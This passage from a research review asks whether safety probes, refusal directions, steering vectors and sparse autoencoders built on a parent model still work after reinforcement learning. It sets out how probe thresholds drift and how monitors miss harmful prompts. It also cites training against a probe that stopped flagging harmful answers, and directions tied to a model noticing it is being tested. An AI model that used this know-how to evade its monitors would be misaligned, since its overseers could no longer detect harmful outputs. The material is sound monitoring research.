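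This ratio is the *r* in *r* cos θ, and Elcock and colleagues don't report the angle θ. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the clusters made a quarter turn, *r* is 1 even though the old probe does no better than chance. Nabi's study reports the angle but not the change in distance, so neither study shows how much separation an old probe would keep.

Differences in training strength also make it hard to credit GRPO itself with the better result. The GRPO runs lasted 150 or 200 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, whereas supervised fine-tuning lasted 351 or 420 steps at two to four times that rate. Each combination of model, method and task had only one run. However, the GRPO learning rate was not especially low for reinforcement learning, since it was five times that of the runs in *The Path Not Taken* and close to the level at which Miahi and Belilovsky's runs became unstable.

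GRPO also changed some of Llama-3.1-8B's behavior. It improved resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and reduced endorsement of stereotypes, but made the model hallucinate more on one test.

### Refusal

Refusal directions are a harder test of stability, because developers often train models specifically to refuse. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) compared refusal directions across the released checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR were all closely aligned with the final model's. Shiromani found that more than half of the stored weights changed during DPO, so the direction evidently remained stable without a very sparse update.

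The pretrained OLMo model hardly refused anything, so a developer who wants to reuse a refusal direction would take it from the fine-tuned model. A comparison starting from the pretrained model would mix the changes that created refusal behaviour with the later changes from reinforcement learning.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, so training created the behaviour. They used three methods on each model: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on examples that explain why a request is safe or harmful, and ORPO, which learns from stored answers.

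All three methods produced refusal directions that differed from the parent model's and from one another's. Ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO gave the most similar directions, but the cosine between them fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in the later layers of Gemma-2-9B. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test methods that generate new answers during training, such as GRPO, so these results don't show how far such methods would move the direction. They do show that the refusal direction depends on the training method when the model is learning refusal. The usual argument that RLVR doesn't change safety concepts because it trains on mathematics wouldn't apply to a run that rewards refusals.

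The cosine between two refusal directions also depends on the prompts used to fit them. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), directions fitted to small random subsets of a prompt set had an average cosine of 0.96 with a reference direction from the same set. When the reference came from a different set, XSTest, the average fell to 0.70, an angle of about 46 degrees, even though no training took place between the measurements. Someone who used one set of prompts for the parent and another for the trained model could mistake that difference for an effect of training. Tsatsos, Nabi, and Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same prompts for each model.

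### Steering

A direction can stay nearly the same while its effect on behaviour changes. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* gives an example involving backtracking, where a model interrupts its reasoning with a word such as "Wait". The researchers computed a steering vector from a base model's activations. Adding the vector to a related reasoning model made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not.

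A vector computed from the reasoning model's own activations had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the first vector and behaved the same way. The direction already existed in the base model. Later training seems to have given it an effect on the output, and training could presumably remove such an effect too. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it shows why neither cosine similarity nor a probe's AUC can replace a steering test.

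Most steering experiments that involve reinforcement learning add what training changed to the original model. Oh and colleagues took the changes that reinforcement learning had made to a robot model's shift vectors and added them to the original model at different strengths. On three sets of tasks, the best strength recovered 50%, 60% and 90% of the improvement from training. On LIBERO-Spatial, one of the three sets, success rose from 85.0% to 92.0%, compared with 96.6% after full reinforcement learning.

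The best strength depended on the task. Half strength worked best on LIBERO-Goal, where double strength lowered success from 82.8% to 73.2%, but double strength worked best on LIBERO-Object. Similarly, an old steering vector might need a new strength after training, even if its direction were still right.

Meral and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors from scratch on a frozen image model, and these produced larger gains than two fully trained versions of the model. In a user study, people preferred images made with such vectors to the parent's images 60% to 65% of the time, and rated them about equal to images from full training. These results show that the parent's activations respond well to new vectors, but not whether the parent's old vectors would work in the trained model.

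The closest evidence comes from Sinii and colleagues. Their vectors helped or harmed an instruction-tuned model depending on which Qwen model the vectors came from. Instruction tuning usually changes a model much more than RLVR does, so vectors may transfer better after a short reinforcement learning run than these results suggest.

Sparse autoencoders trained on base models have also had mixed results after instruction tuning. Tsatsos cites a test in which researchers replaced a chat model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. The chat version of Mistral-7B kept 98.85% with the base model's autoencoder, compared with 99.01% with one trained on the chat model itself. For an early two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

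### Why the measured turns differ so much

In Tsatsos's reinforcement learning checkpoints, activations moved by at most 1.8% of their length. Nabi's figures imply a movement of about 16% after the first layer, if the activations kept roughly the same length, and much more in later layers. At 16%, the earlier bound limits the direction's rotation only if the class averages are more than 32% of the activation length apart. Both results are therefore geometrically reasonable, but it remains unclear why activations moved so much further in one study than in the other.

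The choice of concept probably explains some of the difference between the angles, since Nabi's contrast between mathematics problems and trivia is much closer to the training task than Tsatsos's safety direction. But Xia and colleagues found that a direction similar to Nabi's turned only 5 to 6 degrees in larger Qwen3 models, so the concept alone is unlikely to explain a turn of 63 degrees.

In Nabi's model, the cosine was lowest in the middle of the network, which a single average or a test at one layer would not show. Xia and colleagues used the final layer, where Nabi's cosine had partly recovered, so layer depth could explain some of the difference between those two studies. Depth is unlikely to explain the difference from Tsatsos, who mostly chose layers from the middle of the network onwards and found that the safety direction had turned at every layer in his distilled models.

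The choice of starting model could explain more than any of these. Tsatsos's checkpoints came from reinforcement learning directly on known base models, Elcock and colleagues trained their own models from known starting models, and the OLMo checkpoints form a documented sequence. Nabi's 60-degree turn, the only very large one, comes from the only comparison whose starting weights are uncertain. If those were the pretrained weights, a large turn would be unsurprising, since instruction tuning alone turned the safety direction by up to 34 degrees in Tsatsos's study, and Qwen's assistant training also taught the model to reason before answering. Nabi's result is a good reason to measure a direction again after reinforcement learning, but weak evidence that a short GRPO run usually turns one by 60 degrees.

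## What evidence would justify reusing a tool after reinforcement learning

A sparsity figure alone can't justify reusing an old tool, but most of the missing evidence takes little effort to collect. The table lists this evidence roughly in order of effort, with the part of the argument each item tests.

| Evidence | What it requires | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The exact parent and its settings | Release notes or training logs | Whether the comparison isolates the reinforcement learning |
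| Update size and an exact count of changed weights | Both sets of weights | Whether the weights changed little |
| Activation change at the tool's own layer and tokens | Unlabelled text, run through both models | Whether a small weight change meant a small activation change |
| That change projected onto the probe's weights | The same activations | Whether the movement affects the probe's scores |
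| False alarms at the old threshold | Harmless prompts | Whether the alarm setting still works |
| The old probe against a new one, with control directions | Labelled prompts | Whether the old direction still separates the classes |
| A steering test | Generated answers and a way to score them | Whether the direction still affects behaviour |

The first three rows can't determine whether to reuse a tool, because a probe can keep working after a large movement or fail after a small one. They are still useful because they often explain failures found in later tests.

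### The parent and the weights

A concept direction can change a lot in one stage of training and very little in the next. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) fitted a direction that separates prompts framed as tests from prompts framed as ordinary use. They did this at several training stages of OLMo 3, a family of open models. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, the directions at different stages were less than 4 degrees apart (cosines of at least 0.998). They were about 44 degrees from the pretrained model's direction in the 7-billion-parameter version (cosine 0.72) and about 34 degrees from it in the 32-billion-parameter version (cosine 0.83).

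RLVR is the last stage of OLMo 3's training, according to *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). Someone who compared the final model with the pretrained one would therefore attribute a concept direction's rotation to reinforcement learning even if it happened before that stage began.

The record should also include the model's settings. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes for harmful prompts unchanged through 16 public model updates. Some of those updates also changed how the model encodes token positions, or the default text that the chat format puts before a conversation. New default text can change the activations even if the weights stay the same. A comparison should either keep the prompt format fixed or treat the new format as part of the update.

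The next evidence to report is the size of the update and the number of parameters that changed, based on an exact comparison of stored values in a stated number format. It helps to report both for the whole model and for the layers up to the one the tool reads. If a probe reads the output of layer 14 in a 32-layer model, changes in layers 15 to 32 can't affect its score on a fixed text, because those layers come later in the computation. Those changes can still affect what the model writes, and therefore what the probe reads later in a conversation.

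### Activations where the tool reads them

The activation comparison should use the tool's own layer and token positions. A probe that monitors responses should be tested on responses, even if prompts are easier to collect. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested old probes after LoRA fine-tuning and after quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits. In 12 comparisons, AUC fell by 0.030 for probes that read prompts and by 0.082 for probes that read responses. Duan didn't test reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, so there is good reason to expect changes at response tokens too.

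Some of the test text should come from the trained model. Its answers may differ from the parent's in length, layout or wording, which could affect a probe's output even if both models had identical activations on any given text. To separate this effect from that of the changed weights, researchers can run both models' answers through each model. They can then measure the effect of the weights by comparing the models on the same text, and the effect of the writing by comparing the two sets of answers within one model.

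If δ(*x*) is the movement of the activation for input *x*, the old probe's score changes by

$$\Delta s(x) = w \cdot \delta(x)$$

where *w* is the probe's weight vector. If the probe rescales its inputs, the calculation has to use the parent's scaling. The average of Δ*s* over harmless prompts is the shift that can cause false alarms. Subtracting that average from the one for harmful prompts gives the change in the distance between the two classes' scores.

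Shire and Kim's experiments show why the projection is worth computing. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA, once on general instructions and once on safety data. After 25 steps, the average activation for harmless prompts had moved by 28.9 units in the instruction model and 51.2 in the safety model, after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the parent. Both movements were nearly at right angles to the probe's direction, with cosines of −0.001 and 0.041. The distance moved along that direction was about −0.04 units in the instruction model and 2.1 in the safety model. At the same layer, the share of harmful prompts that the old probe flagged rose by 4 percentage points in the instruction model and 27 in the safety model. At the worst layer, false alarms reached 1.6 times their target in the instruction model and 21 times in the safety model.

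Each model came from a single training run, so safety data may not always have this effect. But the comparison does show that a seemingly negligible cosine can matter when the activations move a long way. General similarity measures can miss the problem completely. CKA between the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet false alarms more than tripled.

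### The old probe at its old threshold

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and average 0 for safe prompts and 2 for unsafe ones. The AUC is then Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of safe prompts and 64% of unsafe ones.

Now suppose reinforcement learning adds 1 to every score. The order of the scores is the same, so the AUC is still 0.92. But the safe prompts now average 1, and the share above the threshold is

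$$1 - \Phi(1.645 - 1) \approx 0.26$$

The probe's false alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%. In a service that receives 10,000 safe prompts a day, it would flag about 2,600 instead of 500. It would also catch 91% of unsafe prompts, so a test that measured only detection would make the update seem like an improvement.

If reinforcement learning subtracts 1 instead, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.4%, but the probe catches only 26% of unsafe prompts. A team that monitored only the false-alarm rate could miss this failure.

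The same shift in scores multiplies the false alarm rate by more when the threshold is stricter. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms, adding 1 to every score raises the rate to about 9%, a ninefold increase instead of the fivefold increase at the original 5% threshold. A wider spread also raises the rate, even if the average stays the same. If the safe scores keep their average of 0 but their spread grows from 1 to 1.3, false alarms at the original threshold double to about 10%.

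Shire and Kim measured the same kind of failure in released models. They set each threshold to give 1% false alarms on the earlier model, then used the same threshold on the later one. The table shows five of their comparisons.

| Earlier model → later model | False-alarm rate, later ÷ earlier | Harmful prompts caught, earlier | Harmful prompts caught, later | AUC, earlier | AUC, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
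| Mistral-7B v0.1, base → instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base → SFT | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, DPO → final | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO → final | 0.91 | 82.8% | 81.4% | 0.987 | 0.987 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio is above 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from many random splits of the prompts.) In the second row, the probe began missing most harmful prompts. The AUC barely changed in either case.

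Only the last two rows involve RLVR, and there the old threshold worked almost as well as before. This is good evidence for reusing a harmfulness probe through an RLVR stage that follows other post-training. But it covers only one such stage in each of two models, and Shire and Kim didn't measure sparsity, so they can't say whether sparsity was the reason.

The developer keeps the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, runs them through the new model and counts how many the old probe flags. Shire and Kim tried this on 156 combinations of model update and layer. The check caught 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUC caught 2% of those cases. The check gave a false warning in 11% of the others. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, about 10 flags are normal, give or take 3, so the developer would easily notice a rate of 15%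 but might miss a rise to 1.5%.

If only the threshold is wrong, the same prompts can provide a new one. In nine comparisons, including the first row of the table, this brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target. A new threshold doesn't necessarily restore the detection rate, however. In the Mistral model from the first row, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 39.6% in the parent.

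Setting a new threshold helps less when the two classes have moved closer together. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested old probes on models after fine-tuning had compromised their safety. New thresholds raised average accuracy across the two classes only from 0.602 to 0.713, where guessing gives 0.5, and in some cases they made the probe worse.

The harmless prompts also have to resemble the ones the deployed model receives. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. With the same model, that threshold caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

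### Comparing the old probe with a new one

With labelled prompts, researchers can fit a new probe on the trained model and compare its performance with the old probe's. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, did this for a version of OLMo 3 7B that its developers trained directly from the pretrained model, using GRPO on programming tasks. Each prompt listed pairs of items, added distracting text and asked which item was paired with a given one. They used a probe to decode the right answer from the residual stream.

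As training continued, the accuracy of the pretrained model's probe fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while that of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell from 86.4% to 79.2%. Refitting therefore prevented about half of the loss, 7.8 of the 15 points.

This is the clearest example so far of reinforcement learning alone making an old probe worse. It comes from one line of checkpoints and one concept. The reward may have affected that concept, because keeping track of which items belong together is useful in programming. The result doesn't contradict the stable thresholds in OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, where the probes were meant to detect harmful prompts and reinforcement learning came after two other stages.

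Researchers need to train the new probe with the same prompts and number of labels as the old one, and choose its layer the same way. Otherwise, the comparison partly measures how well they built each probe. The new probe may also do better than the old one ever did, as in Tsatsos's study. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), newly fitted probes for true and false statements made fewer errors after OLMo 3's post-training, whatever the number of labels.

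Published tests usually require a probe to work well on the model it was trained on before applying it to another. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) kept only the layers where a probe reached an AUC of at least 0.95 on its training data, checked that the probes generalised within the original model, and then applied them unchanged to fine-tuned versions. Duan required an AUC of at least 0.75 on the parent model and counted a probe as out of date if its AUC then fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70. By Duan's rules, none of the probes in Shire and Kim's main comparisons was out of date, even though the false-alarm rate of one rose to 15%. A test therefore needs a separate limit for the false-alarm rate.

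An acceptable AUC after a repair doesn't show that the tool's false-alarm rate is still on target. Duan used unlabelled text to fit a map from the new model's activations back to the parent's. By a standard based on AUC, the map repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. Shire and Kim tried a similar map on their own probes, and the AUC remained acceptable. But with one way of fitting the map, the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 comparisons.

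Control directions like those Tsatsos built show whether a change in direction is specific to the concept. Researchers should also refit the probe on different samples of the parent's own prompts to measure how much the fits differ without any training in between. Hardware adds very little noise. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on two types of processor, the false-alarm rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value.

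A classifier that uses only the words of the prompt is another useful control. On XSTest, the best one Tsatsos tried had an AUC of 0.728, well below any of the probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, while the weakest probe had 0.669. A probe that mostly detects alarming words might transfer easily because both models receive the same words, but this would be weak evidence that a deeper concept had survived.

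Finally, a study of whether probes survive reinforcement learning needs at least one checkpoint that has clearly changed, unlike the ones Tsatsos left out of his main study. A developer who only wants to deploy one of those checkpoints just needs good results on that model, even though they don't predict what a longer run would do.

### When the reward bears on the concept

A probe needs stricter testing when the reward is related to the concept the probe detects, such as when a harmfulness probe is reused after training that rewards refusals. If the reward includes the probe's score, training directly favours changes in the activations the probe reads. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training in which a fixed probe's scores fell until it no longer flagged harmful answers, even though harmful and harmless answers remained separable.

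The test needs newly labelled harmful examples, including answers from the trained model. Harmless prompts alone are not enough, because the false-alarm rate improves as the probe stops detecting anything. The test also needs to be repeated during the run, because a good result at step 200 is weak evidence about step 2,000 if the reward keeps pushing the scores in the same direction.

The reward can also affect a concept indirectly. Zhu and colleagues rewarded only right answers, but their training still moved activations towards the parent's long-reasoning mode. So it's worth identifying before training which properties high-scoring answers tend to share, and testing the probes for those properties more strictly.

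### Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Evidence for reusing a steering vector should show that adding it still has the intended effect. Heidari and colleagues found directions that steered OLMo 3 models towards saying that they were being tested. The directions were nearly identical in all the later stages of OLMo 3, but their effects on behaviour differed. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the effect grew with each stage. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it was strongest in the pretrained model, weaker after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and stronger again in the final reasoning model. A cosine of 0.998 between directions therefore doesn't guarantee that the old steering strength is still right.

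A steering test should try several strengths on the trained model and compare the vector with random vectors of the same length. When Du and colleagues did this with their layout features, the benefit peaked at a moderate strength, and random directions produced no such peak. Very strong steering can break a model. Heidari and colleagues got empty answers from Qwen3-32B at some settings.

The test should also count the correct answers that steering makes wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, towards the answer that a probe had read from its activations. At an early pretraining checkpoint, this corrected 56 of 298 errors, while random vectors corrected 12. But overall accuracy fell from 25.5% to 23.8%, because steering also turned right answers into wrong ones. At the end of pretraining, the same method raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. These checkpoints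 didn't involve reinforcement learning, but a vector reused after it could also pass a test limited to questions the model got wrong and still lower overall accuracy.

A sparse autoencoder first has to reconstruct the new model's activations about as well as it reconstructed the parent's. Researchers can measure the reconstruction error directly or repeat the text-prediction test used on Mistral-7B. For either test, they should use the parent's dictionary unchanged, whereas Du and colleagues used one that was also trained on later checkpoints.

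Features can change meaning even when reconstruction stays good. Tsatsos cites a study of base and chat models in which the base model's dictionaries reconstructed chat activations only 7% to 8% worse, but the features fired in different patterns. To check a feature's meaning, researchers can collect the passages where it fires most strongly in each model and have someone describe both sets without knowing which model each came from. They can also remove the feature where it fires and see whether the output changes in the way its label implies. They can limit these checks to the features a monitor uses, which may be only 20 out of thousands.

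### An experiment to decide between the two views

The best test of the sparsity argument would start many training runs from one parent model. Half would use reinforcement learning and half supervised fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems, with several learning rates and random seeds. Researchers would save checkpoints throughout, then compare pairs, one from each method, that had improved by the same amount on new problems. Elcock and colleagues used both methods to train models from known parents but didn't match the models on improvement.

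Before training, the researchers would fit probes on the parent model for several concepts, including harmfulness and the distinction between reasoning and recall. Privacy would be a good addition, because Duan found that probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUC in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for refusal probes. In a few extra runs, the researchers could reward one of the concepts directly.

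At each checkpoint, the researchers would measure how well the old probe separates the classes compared with a new probe, and the old probe's false-alarm rate at its original threshold. They would then test whether sparsity, update size or activation drift best predicts those results. The projection onto the probe's weights would probably predict them better than all three, but it is too close to the result itself to be a useful comparison.

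A simple correlation across all the runs would be misleading. Reinforcement learning usually produces sparser updates than supervised fine-tuning, so sparsity could predict probe transfer just by identifying the training method. To separate the two, the researchers need to vary sparsity within each method, and they can do much of this by editing finished models:

- Multiply an update by 0.5 or 2 in float32. This changes its size and leaves the number of changed weights the same.
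- Return the half of the weights that changed least to their old values. If the changes follow a bell curve around zero and every weight has changed, sparsity rises from 0% to 50%, but the norm of the update shrinks by less than 4%.
- Round a float32 model to bfloat16. Sparsity may rise a great deal while the model changes little, though rounding sometimes affects behaviour too, so this needs checking.

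If sparsity protects concept directions, probes should transfer better to the models with more unchanged weights, even when the updates are the same size. If it doesn't, resetting the least-changed weights to their original values should make little difference to transfer, while doubling the update should often make it worse. Reinforcement learning could also preserve directions better than supervised fine-tuning at the same improvement and update size, but for reasons other than sparsity. Developers would then have a reason to trust old probes more after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

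The analysis should test its predictions on whole runs and concepts that it hasn't used, because neighbouring checkpoints in a run are too similar to count as separate evidence. Duan's study is a useful example. It predicted AUC loss from the type of update, the concept, the layer and measurements of the parent model, then tested those predictions on types of update it had left out. The rank correlation with the actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for simple group averages. Sparsity wasn't among the predictors. In the new experiment, adding it would have to improve a prediction that already uses training method, update size and drift.

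A smaller version of the experiment could start with existing models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three lines of OLMo 3 7B that start from the same pretrained model. Two begin with supervised fine-tuning, and one uses only reinforcement learning. The lines also differ in training data and purpose, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of sparsity. Researchers could still use them to try out the measurements and estimate how many new runs the full experiment needs.
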